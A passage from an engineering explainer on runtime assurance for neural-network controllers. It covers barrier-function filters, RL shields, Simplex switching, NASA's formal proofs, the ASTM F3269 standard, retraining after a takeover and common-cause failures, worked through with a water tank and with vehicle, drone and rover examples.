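minimise ‖u − u_desired‖², subject to dB/dt ≥ −α(B) and u within the actuators' range.

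Hobbs and colleagues call this kind of limiter an active set invariance filter, because it keeps the plant in the safe set if it starts there. The filter takes the requested command and the plant's state as inputs. Its designer needs the function B and a model of how the state responds to commands. If the state's rate of change depends linearly on the command, the condition is also linear in the command and the problem is a quadratic program, a standard type that computers can solve quickly.

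With one valve, the solution is the smaller of the request and the bound, but with two it can be less obvious. Suppose the tank has two identical inflow valves whose openings may add up to no more than 0.6, and the network requests 0.9 and 0.3. The closest permitted pair is 0.6 and 0, so the filter shuts the second valve completely. If that valve supplies an ingredient the process needs, openings of 0.45 and 0.15 would probably be better, although they are further from the request. A designer can change how the filter measures distance, but has to know which departures from the request matter.

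The condition restricts the command only if the command affects dB/dt. A car's accelerator changes its speed, and only later its position, so the distance d to an obstacle cannot serve as B. The stopping condition from the previous section can. For a car with speed s that can brake at 1 m/s², B = 2d − s². If u is the acceleration, then dB/dt = −2s(1 + u), and with α(B) = 0.5B the condition becomes

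2s(1 + u) ≤ 0.5 × (2d − s²).

At 4 m/s, the car may accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s² when it is 20 m from the obstacle. At the same speed, it must brake at 0.75 m/s² or harder at 10 m, and fully at 8 m. A monitor that switched to a backup controller would allow full acceleration almost until the last moment and then brake as hard as possible. Hobbs and colleagues note that such switching can wear out actuators and make passengers uncomfortable. The filter intervenes more smoothly but needs more computation, and it was slightly more cautious in their simulations.

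When no one can write down B for the whole safe set, an implicit filter can instead predict the path the system would follow under a backup control law, and accept only commands that keep that path safe. The filter has to calculate how the whole path would shift if the present state changed slightly, so the backup law must not have sharp corners. One use of smooth clamps is to limit the law's output without adding such corners.

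The Robotarium, a laboratory where people submit programs over the internet to drive a group of small robots, is protected by an explicit filter, with a formula for B. The operators cannot verify every program, so they treat each one as a black box and let the filter change its commands only as much as needed to avoid collisions. The safe set is easy to calculate because, in the planning model, commands set a robot's velocity directly.

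In reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, researchers often call such mechanisms shields. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes filters that replace an unsafe command from pre-emptive shielding, which removes the unsafe options before the network chooses. If the tank's valve had only the settings 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, a pre-emptive shield at 9.5 m would let the network choose only 0, 0.25 or 0.5.

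### No safe command, a wrong model, a weak actuator

The filter's guarantee holds only if every point in the safe set has an available command that satisfies the condition. Outside the set, there may be no such command. At 9.85 m, for example, the tank's rule requires u ≤ −0.1, but the valve cannot take water out, so the optimisation has no solution. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for this case, which for the tank would command "shut".

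Two constraints can also conflict even when the plant could satisfy either one alone. For example, an aircraft may be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design in which the aircraft deals with the most critical danger first, so it might avoid the ground but cross the airspace boundary. This design requires someone to decide in advance which constraint matters more.

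Some errors in the model do little damage with the state-dependent limiter. With a fixed trip point, a second pump that doubled the flow through the valve let the level reach 10.10 m. With the limiter, the level would rise twice as fast as intended at 9.5 m, but the permitted opening would still shrink to zero at 9.80 m. The valve would have to move at up to 0.2 per second, which it can do, so the level would stay below 9.80 m.

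An inflow that bypasses the valve is more dangerous. If a leaking pipe adds 0.01 m per second, the tank overflows 30 s after the level passes 9.70 m, even with the valve shut. The designer can allow for a leak of this size by adding it to the condition:

0.05u + 0.01 ≤ 0.1 × (9.80 − h).

This lowers the permitted opening from 0.6 to 0.4 at 9.5 m, and to zero at 9.70 m. If the leak continues above 9.70 m, no valve setting satisfies the condition, and the tank needs a drain or a way to stop the leak. A robust filter can guarantee safety only against disturbances that the available actuators can counteract.

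Actuators may also be weaker than modeled. Suppose the car's worn brakes deliver only 0.5 m/s² instead of 1. At 10 m and 4 m/s, the filter calculates that B is positive and commands braking at 0.75 m/s². The car needs 16 m to stop, so a collision is already certain. Clamping the filter's output to what the brakes can deliver would not help, because the true safe set is smaller than the one the filter uses. The designer would have to recalculate B for weaker brakes.

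### Training a network with the limiter in place

Training with a limiter can protect an expensive machine while the network experiments, and it lets the network adapt to the limiter's interventions. *FAITH* (2026) tested the benefit of adaptation using a learned filter as the limiter. A network that was not trained through the filter earned less task reward because it had not adapted, and safety also fell slightly. Training a network through an already trained filter worked about as well as training the two together.

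The network may come to rely on the limiter. If the tank's network earns reward only for keeping the tank full, it may learn to request u = 1 all the time and leave the limiter to reduce that value when necessary. The tank would work well until the limiter failed.

To find out how often this happens, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 networks in simulation, with ten random starting points for each of 88 set-ups. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the limiter enforced a maximum speed that fell as the spacecraft approached its target. They tested the trained networks with the limiter on and off. The results below are for one learning algorithm on the two-dimensional docking task, with a limiter that switched to a backup controller at the edge of a precomputed safe set.

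| Training | Success, limiter on | Success, limiter off | Interventions per run, limiter on | Violations per run, limiter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limiter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 269 | 132 |
| No limiter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Limiter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Limiter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The networks in the third row did not depend on the limiter to succeed, but with it off, they broke a safety limit on 155 steps of an average 230-step run. Training with the limiter was probably not the main cause, since networks trained without it or any penalty also broke the limits on 132 steps. Neither group's training encouraged it to stay within the limits. The penalty made much more difference than the limiter, which agrees with Hamilton and colleagues' conclusion that a well-designed reward generally matters more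 than safe exploration.

In other set-ups, the networks clearly depended on the limiter. One limiter simulated its backup controller instead of using a precomputed set. When the researchers turned it off, success at the two-dimensional task fell from 92 to 34 per cent for networks trained without a penalty, and from 73 to 46 per cent for those trained with one. In three dimensions, networks trained with the penalty did as well without the limiter as with it, and so did the pendulum networks, with or without a penalty. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that networks "sometimes" become dependent, and note that the random starting point affects the outcome.

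Training worked badly when the researchers recorded the limiter's corrected command as though the network had chosen it, instead of penalising the network. The resulting networks kept a pendulum within bounds for all 200 steps with the limiter on, but for an average of only 65 with it off.

Networks trained with active set invariance filters began to succeed earlier but needed more practice to reach a high reward. With the implicit filter, they did not improve at all on the three-dimensional task. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the filter's frequent small corrections keep the network from exploring near the boundary. They recommend training with the switching limiter and a precomputed set. Which limiter is better in operation remains open, since smooth intervention may matter more there.

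A later experiment found that a limiter could improve performance as well as safety. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the network chose both a command and how long to wait before issuing the next one, in order to communicate less often. Disabling the limiter and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.308 to 0.167 s for a pole balanced on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 s for a small drone. The experiment disabled both together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

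The number of interventions also affects the safety argument, which assumed one demand a year. A limiter that intervenes on 242 steps of a 349-step run is effectively part of the normal control system, so its failures per hour matter more than its probability of failure on demand. The tank's owners should therefore penalise interventions during training and count the violations in a simulation with the limiter off before they connect the network to the valve.

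### Checking the constraints in advance at CERN

Engineers can also try to prove before operation that a network will respect its limits. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is exploring neural networks for tasks such as regulating cooling towers and steering particle beams. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a 2025 review by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, examines how to state and verify constraints on such networks. It leaves out methods that correct a network during operation and lists runtime monitoring among the topics for future work.

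The distinction between static and feedback-loop properties parallels the one between a clamp and a state-dependent limit. A static property concerns a single step, such as whether the network's output stays in a permitted range for a given set of inputs. The best tools can check some static properties of networks with tens of thousands of neurons, although a clamp can enforce a simple output range without a proof. A feedback-loop property concerns the plant over time, such as whether a temperature ever exceeds 60°C. Proving it requires a model of the plant, and most methods that calculate the reachable states cover only a limited number of steps. Fink and colleagues consider barrier functions attractive for temperature control, but finding valid ones for large networks is still a research problem.

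In the workflow they describe, even stating the constraint takes several specialists. A safety engineer identifies what must not happen, a control engineer turns this into limits on the plant, and a formal methods specialist writes those limits in a form that verification software can use. They report that misunderstandings between these fields are common and that the process often takes several rounds. A limiter's designer has to do similar work to turn "the tank must not overflow" into 9.80 m and a factor of 0.1.

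Fink and colleagues also point out that IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, does not currently consider neural networks for safety functions. A conventional limiter around a neural network avoids this problem, but a learned filter like the one in *FAITH* does not.

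## Handing control to a trusted backup controller

At 9.85 m, the tank's limiter had no permitted command left, so a backup controller had to shut the valve. Engineers usually arrange such a takeover with the Simplex architecture, whose inventors wanted to test new controllers and update old ones while the plant was running. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to 1998 and the idea to computer scientist Lui Sha's phrase "using simplicity to control complexity".

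Simplex has four parts: an unproven controller (here the neural network), a monitor, a switch and a backup controller. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, the backup only has to keep the plant safe or bring it back to safety. The tank's backup can only shut the valve, so it cannot run the process, but it is easy to prove safe. A second copy of the network could run the process but would share the first copy's faults, which is why *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours pairing different kinds of algorithm over duplicating one.

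### One control cycle

Suppose the tank's monitor runs once a second. The level reads 9.88 m, the valve is half open, and the network outputs a command to open it fully.

1. The network and the backup each compute a command. The network's is u = 1 and the backup's is "shut".
2. The monitor predicts the plant's state one second ahead under the network's command. The valve moves by 0.25 per second, so it would be three quarters open, with the level at 9.91 m.
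3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still recover from that state. Closing the valve from there would add 0.06 m, and the sensor may read 0.05 m low, so the level could reach 10.02 m.
4. The monitor rejects the command, and the switch connects the valve to the backup. The valve closes from half open, which adds less than 0.03 m, and the true level peaks at 9.96 m or lower.

If the network had commanded the valve to stay half open, the same calculation would have given 9.98 m and the monitor would have allowed the command. The monitor tests the predicted state because the present state is still recoverable, but the state a second later might not be.

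With several backup controllers, the monitor also has to record which of them can return the plant to safety. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. In each cycle, the monitor checks for a backup that could recover from the predicted state, starting with the fastest. If it finds one, it passes the network's command and records that backup. If it finds none, the backup recorded in the previous cycle takes over, because the previous check covered the robot's current state.

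The check was quick (0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst) because most of the work of finding the recoverable states happened at design time. Predicting one step ahead was enough when the simulated robot behaved exactly like the model. For more realistic conditions, Jäger and colleagues had to use simulations to determine how far ahead the monitor should predict.

### Three claims to prove

Winther and Fredriksen consider a plant whose conventional control logic already keeps it safe. The owners add a neural network and keep the old logic as the backup. To show that the upgraded plant is safe, they must support three claims:

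- The monitor detects that the plant has left defined bounds, and transfers control before the plant becomes unsafe.
- The old logic can avoid an unsafe state once it has control.
- Neither the network nor the monitor can cause the old logic to fail.

The first claim depends mostly on timing. For the second, Winther and Fredriksen want separate evidence that the old controller is safe as a backup, even if it has run for years without an accident. That record comes from a controller that was always in charge, whereas a backup takes over only when the plant is already close to danger. Suppose the tank's old controller held the level near 7 m and closed the valve slowly to avoid pressure surges. It might never have overflowed the tank, but it could do so if it took over at 9.88 m.

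The third claim depends on which computers, sensors and power supplies the parts share, and the next section deals with it.

If the plant also has an independent safety function, such as the tank's high-level cut-off, the monitor and the old logic only have to keep the network from triggering that function too often.

### NASA's machine-checked proof

In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues (2024) at NASA's Langley Research Center proved a general rule for Simplex switching using PVS, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The rule uses three conditions on the plant's state. S is the safety property, M is the condition under which the network may keep control, and G is a condition from which the backup can keep the plant safe. For the tank, S is a level of at most 10.0 m, G is h + 0.10p² ≤ 10.0, and M is a stricter version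 of G that leaves room for delay and sensor error.

The system never violates S if the designer can prove that:

- at the start, S holds, and so does M or G;
- if the network runs from a safe state and the monitor checks M at least every τ seconds, S stays true, and M or G holds whenever the run ends;
- from any state that satisfies G, the backup keeps S true for as long as it runs.

The second and third of these conditions closely match Winther and Fredriksen's first two claims. Their claim about interference has no counterpart. In NASA's model, either the network or the backup is in control at any moment and neither can disturb the other, so the proof assumes that the two are independent.

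The rule says nothing about how the network works. Slagel and colleagues illustrated it with a vehicle that must not come within a set distance of a wall. An unspecified controller accelerates the vehicle at up to A, and the backup brakes at A. While working on the proof, they discovered that it required a limit on the time between checks:

τ = √(distance available / A).

With 100 m available and A = 1 m/s², the time between monitor checks can be at most 10 s. In that time, a vehicle starting from rest can cover 50 m and reach 10 m/s, and it then needs the remaining 50 m to stop. If the monitor checked every 11 s, the vehicle could cover 60.5 m and would need another 60.5 m to stop, exceeding the available distance by 21 m.

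The example assumes that the brakes always deliver A, that the network cannot accelerate harder than A, and that the monitor's position and speed readings are exact. Slagel and colleagues also set aside the practical difficulties of installing such a system in a real vehicle.

Their first rule did not specify when the network gets control back. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues added a safety rule for systems that switch in both directions, and another for showing that the backup can return the plant to a state where the network may resume control. They applied the framework to three drone operations, and two of the proofs required a limit on the time between checks. For example, a drone following another must check its distance at least every (V_max − V_min)/A seconds. If both drones fly at between V_min = 5 m/s and V_max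 = 15 m/s, and the follower can brake at A = 2 m/s², it must check at least every 5 s.

### Plants that cannot stop

A vehicle heading toward a wall can use a simple backup controller, because it is safe once it has stopped. Nuclear reactors have trip systems that shut them down, and railway signals turn to "stop" when certain faults occur. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup controller needs somewhere to steer it and enough room to turn.

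One of NASA's drone examples calculates how much room the backup controller needs. An unproven controller flies a fixed-wing aircraft inside a circular zone with a warning ring around it. When the monitor finds the aircraft in the ring, the backup turns it until it faces the centre, then flies it straight back. The ring must be wide enough for the distance the aircraft can cover between two checks plus twice its largest turning radius. If the aircraft flies at up to 20 m/s in each of the two horizontal directions and turns at 0.2 radians per second, and the monitor checks once a second, the ring must be about 311 m wide. The inner zone needs a radius of more than 400 m, or the aircraft could circle the centre without ever pointing at it. The model leaves out height and wind, and a strong wind could carry the aircraft further during the turn.

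A backup that flies an aircraft also has to keep working until the network resumes control, a pilot takes over or the aircraft lands, so its failure rate per hour matters as well as its probability of failure on demand. The tank's backup has finished its job once it shuts the valve, so the probability of failure on demand describes it well.

Shutting down a plant does not always make it safe immediately. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2020), Phan, Grosu and colleagues simulated an artificial pancreas, a device that delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its backup controller turns off the pump, but insulin already delivered can keep lowering blood glucose. The monitor therefore has to reject any dose that would bring blood glucose below 4 mmol/L even if the pump were turned off afterwards. The tank's slow valve creates the same problem on a scale of seconds.

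### The aviation standard

The standards organisation ASTM International has turned Simplex into a set of requirements, mainly for drones. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) calls the unproven part the "complex function" and a backup a "recovery function". It replaced a 2017 edition and is still in the 2026 volume of ASTM's standards.

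The standard adds a fifth part, an input manager, which checks data before the monitor and the backups use them. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and looks for measurements that contradict one another. On the tank, it could compare the level reading with the measured flows in and out. This check could expose a stuck gauge like the one at Buncefield, because a reading that stayed at 9.0 m while much more liquid entered than left would fail it.

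F3269-21 separates the outer limits, which the plant must never cross, from the threshold at which the monitor acts. For the tank, the outer limit is 10.0 m and the threshold is 9.80 m. A backup controls the plant in the recovery region between them. It may bring the plant back below the threshold, after which the network can resume, or hold it in the recovery region indefinitely. Under the standard, the system fails only if the plant crosses an outer limit.

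If a system has several recovery functions, the monitor needs a priority scheme for choosing among them, such as picking the one with the least risky outcome. The tank's first recovery function could shut the inflow valve. If the level kept rising because that valve had jammed, a second could close the separate valve in the supply pipe and stop the pump. The threshold would have to be lower to leave time for both attempts. The standard requires designers to account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

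Designers must also work out the system's coverage, the set of operating conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one recovery function can deal with it. They may use the system only under those conditions. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to draft the standard, explain that if some conditions are not covered, designers can add a monitor or recovery function or prohibit operation in those conditions.

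In one of the standard's examples, a ground-collision avoidance system like the one on the F-16, the unproven part is the human pilot. In another, it is a machine-learning autopilot that continues to learn in flight. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, a conventional recovery function takes over if the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, and the pilot is a second backup who can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. The pilot's role is difficult to include in a proof like NASA's because nobody can give a firm upper limit on the time a pilot needs to notice a problem and respond.

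### Checking the backup's plan

For some plants, proving that the backup is safe is the hardest part. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) notes that engineers can derive a backup and a switching rule directly if the plant and its limits are linear, but have no direct method otherwise. The paper's variant, Black-Box Simplex, does not need this proof because the monitor checks each plan the backup produces.

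In each cycle, the network proposes a command, and the backup extends it into a full plan that should end in a state where the plant can safely remain. For the tank, the plan might be "valve at 0.8 for one second, then shut". The monitor simulates the plan. If it is safe, the monitor stores it and sends the plan's first command to the plant. If the plan is unsafe, or the backup crashes or takes too long, the monitor discards it and continues the last plan it stored. The tank would then receive the next command in that plan, "shut".

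The system always has a safe plan to follow because it starts with one that is safe forever, and the monitor replaces a stored plan only with another that is safe forever. A monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this safety proof, so Mehmood and colleagues proved in a second theorem that the network keeps control throughout if its commands are always recoverable, the backup finds a safe plan whenever there is one, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

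In one simulated test of the method, 12 robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side while staying more than 1.7 units apart. The monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times, but every robot reached its target and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

The other case involved F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu advises pairs of aircraft, so Mehmood and colleagues adapted the networks to larger groups, where they sometimes failed. The table compares using these networks directly with using them inside Black-Box Simplex, where the monitor required aircraft to stay at least 1,500 ft apart.

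| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone and Black-Box Simplex were both safe, but the networks alone pushed the aircraft much further off course than necessary. Black-Box Simplex intervened only enough to maintain the required distance.

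The half-foot margin with 15 aircraft is weak evidence of safety, because the monitor apparently predicted the flights with the same model that simulated them. Real aircraft would deviate from the prediction, so the monitor would have to check a range of possible paths. It checked such a range for seven robots in about 2 ms, but the robots' equations are far simpler than the aircraft's.

Computing time is another difficulty. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft on a laptop. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could look only about 7 s ahead in each two-second control cycle, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. A late check would not endanger the aircraft, since they would follow the stored plan, but the advanced controller would often have to give up control unnecessarily.

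### Returning control without rapid switching

After a takeover, early Simplex systems kept the unproven controller disabled until somebody manually re-enabled it. On the tank, this would leave the valve shut and eventually starve the process downstream. But if the monitor returned control as soon as the level fell below the trip point, the network might immediately open the valve again and cause another takeover. Engineers call this rapid switching chattering. F3269-21 recommends that designers prevent chattering and requires them to prevent harmful jolts during a switch.

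The usual remedy is hysteresis, a gap between the condition for taking control away and the condition for returning it. If the tank's backup takes over at 9.80 m and the network resumes only at 9.60 m, the network then keeps control for at least 4 s, even at full flow. Phan and colleagues used the same principle for a small simulated rover. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover counted as recoverable only if the nearest obstacle was at least 0.41 m away, a figure that included its braking distance. The network got control back only when every obstacle was at least 0.81 m away, which ruled out another takeover for the next few time steps.

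A monitor can also simulate what the network would do if it resumed control. For the artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues returned control to the network only if the simulation predicted that the backup would not have to take over again within the next ten time steps. *SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for robots, calculates which states the plant could reach to decide when to switch in either direction. Phan and colleagues describe its condition for switching back as more conservative than theirs, because the plant must stay safe for two time steps whatever the controller does. Since that condition doesn't depend on the network's behavior, the tank's owners would not have to update it after retraining the network.

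Control can also switch rapidly back and forth between several backups. Jäger and colleagues prevent this by allowing a switch only to a backup with a shorter recovery time, so the number of switches in one recovery cannot exceed the number of backups. The network resumes control when the robot is well inside a small region around its path.

Researchers disagree about whether limiters avoid chatter. Hobbs and colleagues found that a filter that adjusts commands intervenes more smoothly than a switch. Jäger and colleagues argue that filters also chatter, because small fluctuations near the boundary turn their constraints on and off. Both can be right, since the result depends on the measurement noise and on how early the filter starts to act. The tank's limiter tightens gradually from 9.30 m, so small fluctuations have little effect.

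Blending the two controllers' commands, with more weight on the backup as danger approaches, would avoid abrupt switches, but Jäger and colleagues warn that the commands can cancel each other out. If the network steers left around a tree and the backup steers right, an equal blend sends the vehicle straight into it.

### Retraining the network after a takeover

A network that resumes unchanged may repeat the mistake that caused the takeover. Phan and colleagues' variant, Neural Simplex, retrains the network while the backup is in control. The network continues to propose commands, but the plant does not receive them. A simulation calculates what each command would have done in the next time step, and the training algorithm penalises any that would have put the plant in a state from which the backup could not recover. Unlike Black-Box Simplex, this variant needs a proven backup.

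Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points. The backup took over in 456 of the runs, which produced about 71,000 retraining updates. They also tested the network without its backup from 1,000 starting points, before and after retraining. The number of runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further samples of ordinary training helped less. After the first 20,000 retraining updates, the network issued fewer unrecoverable commands but earned a slightly lower average reward than at the start.

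The network in the artificial pancreas experiment was deliberately undertrained. The backup had to take over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test without the backup, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs, and the retrained one in none. A well-trained network would probably gain less from retraining because it has less room for improvement.

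Phan and colleagues compared two ways of handling a network's unrecoverable commands during training on a simulated pendulum. One penalised the commands, and the other replaced them with the backup's commands and trained the network on those. Networks trained with the replacements issued an unrecoverable command in every one of 1,000 test runs, while the penalised networks never did. Hamilton and colleagues later had a similar result when they recorded a limiter's corrections as the network's own choices.

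Retraining leaves the safety proof intact but changes how often the plant's safeguards must act. If the tank's network improved as much as the rover's did, demands on the cut-off would fall to about a twelfth, and overflows would become rarer in proportion. However, Phan and colleagues trained and tested the rover among the same 12 obstacles, and they report that it performed well, but not perfectly, in new obstacle fields.

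## Keeping the monitor independent: computers, sensors and perception

The cheapest design for the tank's safeguards would run the network, the monitor and the backup controller on one small computer that reads one level gauge. NASA's proof would not cover this design, because the proof assumes that the network cannot disturb the backup. If the network's program froze the computer while the valve was fully open, the monitor would freeze too and nothing would shut the valve.

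Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables two or more components assumed to be independent. A network and its monitor can share at least ten things that make such a fault possible. The table gives an example of each for the tank, along with the usual way to separate the network from its monitor.

| Shared item | A fault that disables both | Usual separation |
|---|---|---|
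| Processor | The network's calculation overruns and the monitor misses its turn | A processor or core reserved for the monitor |
| Memory | The network's program overwrites the stored trip point | Memory that the network's program cannot write to |
| Operating system | The system crashes and stops every program | A second, simpler operating system |
| Clock | The clock stops, and so do both programs | A timer with its own clock |
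| Power | The supply fails with the valve open | A second supply, or a valve that a spring shuts |
| Sensors | The level gauge sticks at 9.0 m | A separate float switch |
| Actuator path | The inflow valve jams open | A second valve in the supply pipe |
| Plant model | Both assume that the valve shuts in 4 s when it now takes 12 s | Regular timing of the real valve |
| Requirements | The specification omits the second pump | A separate hazard analysis |
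| Development team | One engineer misreads the gauge's units in both programs | Different people and tools |

Sharing a power supply between the network and the monitor does little harm if a spring shuts the valve whenever the power fails. A power cut then disables both but leaves the tank safe. An aircraft has no equivalent of the spring, so its backup needs its own power supply. In Simplex, the network and the backup share a valve by design, taking turns to control it, so the tank still needs the separate shutdown valve.

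The separate timer is called a watchdog. The program must signal the timer once in every set interval, and if the signal does not arrive, the timer raises an error and can restart the processor (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023, *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*). On the tank, it could also release the spring. A watchdog catches a program that has crashed or is stuck in a loop, but not one that gives wrong answers on time. If somebody had typed the trip point as 98.0 m instead of 9.80 m, the monitor would let the tank overflow while still signalling the timer every second.

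### Why copies of software fail together

A tank with two identical float switches is safer than a tank with one, because the switches wear out at different times. Programs don't wear out, however, and two copies of a program given the same inputs will make the same mistakes. Ashmore and his colleagues at Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, collected four cases in which this happened to carefully engineered systems.

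The Ariane 5 rocket carried two units with identical hardware and software to measure its motion. When a number grew too large for the space allotted to it, the active unit shut itself down, as designed. The backup had shut down moments earlier for the same reason, and the rocket was lost. Britain's air traffic service, NATS, kept a secondary flight server ready in case the primary one stopped, but a hidden software fault stopped both. The failure affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers.

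In another case, all the computers on a military aircraft failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. The aircraft kept flying during the interruption, and the pilot did not notice. Dozens of these aircraft were already in service, and engineers found the problem only because a weapons test required unusually detailed recordings.

In June 2020, the three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei. The crew lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and had to brake manually, stopping about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without any other such event, so a long service record is weak evidence that identical computers will not fail together.

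One remedy is to give the copies different inputs, for example from sensors in different places. This helps when a sensor breaks, but working sensors measure much the same situation, so an unusual situation still reaches every copy. Another is to have separate teams write different programs for the same task. That costs more, and it cannot correct a mistake in the requirements, because every team works from the same ones. According to Ashmore and colleagues, Boeing tried separate teams in the project that led to the 777's flight controls, but found that they had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they were no longer independent. In the 777 itself, the parallel computing lanes differed mainly in their processors and compilers.

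The Airbus A320 used two types of flight control computer built around different processors. Each computer had a control channel and a monitoring channel, and there were four different programs in all. When the air conditioning failed on one flight, both computers of one type also failed, because a batch contained a component that did not fully meet the required temperature range. The other type took over. Airbus still treated the diversity as an extra precaution and did not relax its quality checks on any program. Ashmore et al. conclude that engineers cannot rely on design diversity for protection.

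A neural network and a simple monitor are less likely to contain the same programming mistake than two flight control programs, because they have little code or logic in common. The network chooses a valve opening, while the monitor compares a level with a limit. They can still fail together, mostly because they share a computer, sensors or requirements. Even a few such links can matter more than everything else in calculating how often both fail, which the next section covers.

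### Two isolated systems on one chip

The surest way to separate the computers is to buy two. A small drone or robot may not have the room, weight or power for that. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, by Nesti, Salamini and colleagues at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, therefore puts both systems on a single chip and separates them with a hypervisor. This is a small program that runs directly on the hardware and divides it into virtual machines, each with its own operating system. (Three of the researchers have a financial stake in the company that makes the hypervisor. Two of them sit on its board and the third works there.)

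One virtual machine, the "rich" side, runs the network under Linux with the usual machine-learning software. The researchers don't trust this side because the network may be wrong, the large body of software around it gives attackers many openings, and its response times vary. The other virtual machine, the "safe" side, runs the monitor and the backup controller.

The isolation has several layers:

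- The hypervisor gives each side its own processor cores, its own memory and its own devices, and the allocation does not change during operation.
- It can reserve part of the chip's fast cache memory and part of the traffic to main memory for each side, so that a busy network cannot slow the monitor down.
- The two sides communicate through one-way channels. The rich side can read from one and write to the other, and cannot alter anything else on the safe side.
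- The rich side has no connection to the motors. The safe side reads the sensors the monitor depends on, passes the readings to the network, receives a command in return and decides whether to use it.

A late command counts as a fault, so the backup also takes over when Linux is too slow. An attacker who gains control of the Linux side can affect the machine only by sending bad commands, which the monitor treats like bad commands from the neural network. The hypervisor can also watch a virtual machine from outside, shut it down if it behaves abnormally and restore a clean copy. Nesti and colleagues describe these hypervisor functions but did not test them.

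The design was tested on two real machines. The first was a Furuta pendulum, a pole that must stay upright at the end of a rotating arm. The network had 769 adjustable parameters and learned its task in simulation. Linux and the network ran on three processor cores, and the safe side ran on another core under a small operating system designed for precise timing. The monitor ran every 2 ms and the controllers every 4 ms.

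The monitor combined the angles and speeds of the pole and arm into a single index. The index is 0 when the pendulum is at rest upright and 1 at the edge of an estimated region from which the backup can recover. The backup took over when the index reached 1, and the network regained control when the index fell below 0.1. In one recorded run, somebody pushed the pendulum, the network drove it towards instability, and the backup took over and steadied it before the network resumed.

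Strictly, the monitor should have checked the predicted next state, as the tank's monitor does, but the researchers skipped this check to save computing time. They argued that the estimated region was much smaller than the true one. They also sampled states on its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent and found none that were unrecoverable, though they acknowledged that sampling cannot guarantee that none exist.

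The timing results come from 10,000 samples:

| Step | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the sensors | 0.8 µs | 2.4 µs |
| Computing the index | 0.2 µs | 0.4 µs |
| Deciding which controller to use | 0.1 µs | 3.1 µs |
| Round trip to the network, including its calculation | 289 µs | 3,976 µs |

The slowest round trip took 3,976 µs of the 4,000 µs available, and one of the next 10,000 could be slower. A round trip that missed the deadline would cause an unneeded intervention rather than a fall, because the backup does not wait for the network. But a larger network on the same chip would often miss the deadline.

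The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove a 20 m corridor course with two turns. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, scanned the surroundings ten times a second. The safe side reduced each scan to three distances, one straight ahead and one 45 degrees to each side. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safe side capped its speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person acknowledged the stop.

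Nesti and colleagues tested the limits by commanding the rover straight at a wall at close to its maximum speed of about 3 m/s, and set the distances so that it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the safe side triggered a stop within one 100 ms lidar cycle. They also simulated an attack in which an outside signal doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The rover weaved more and the safe side repeatedly cut its speed, but the rover completed the course without an emergency stop. In separate measurements, more than 99 per cent of round trips between the two sides took 10 µs or less, and all 3,000 recorded cycles finished within the 100 ms allowed.

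These results support the isolation more than they support the choice of limits. The tests covered one corridor, which was only about 2 m wide, so the researchers made the side zones small to avoid constant stops. They justified the small zones partly by the network's top speed of 1 m/s, but that limit was on the rich side, and the simulated attack removed it. The rover did not hit anything, but a clamp on the safe side would have kept the 1 m/s assumption valid with almost no overhead.

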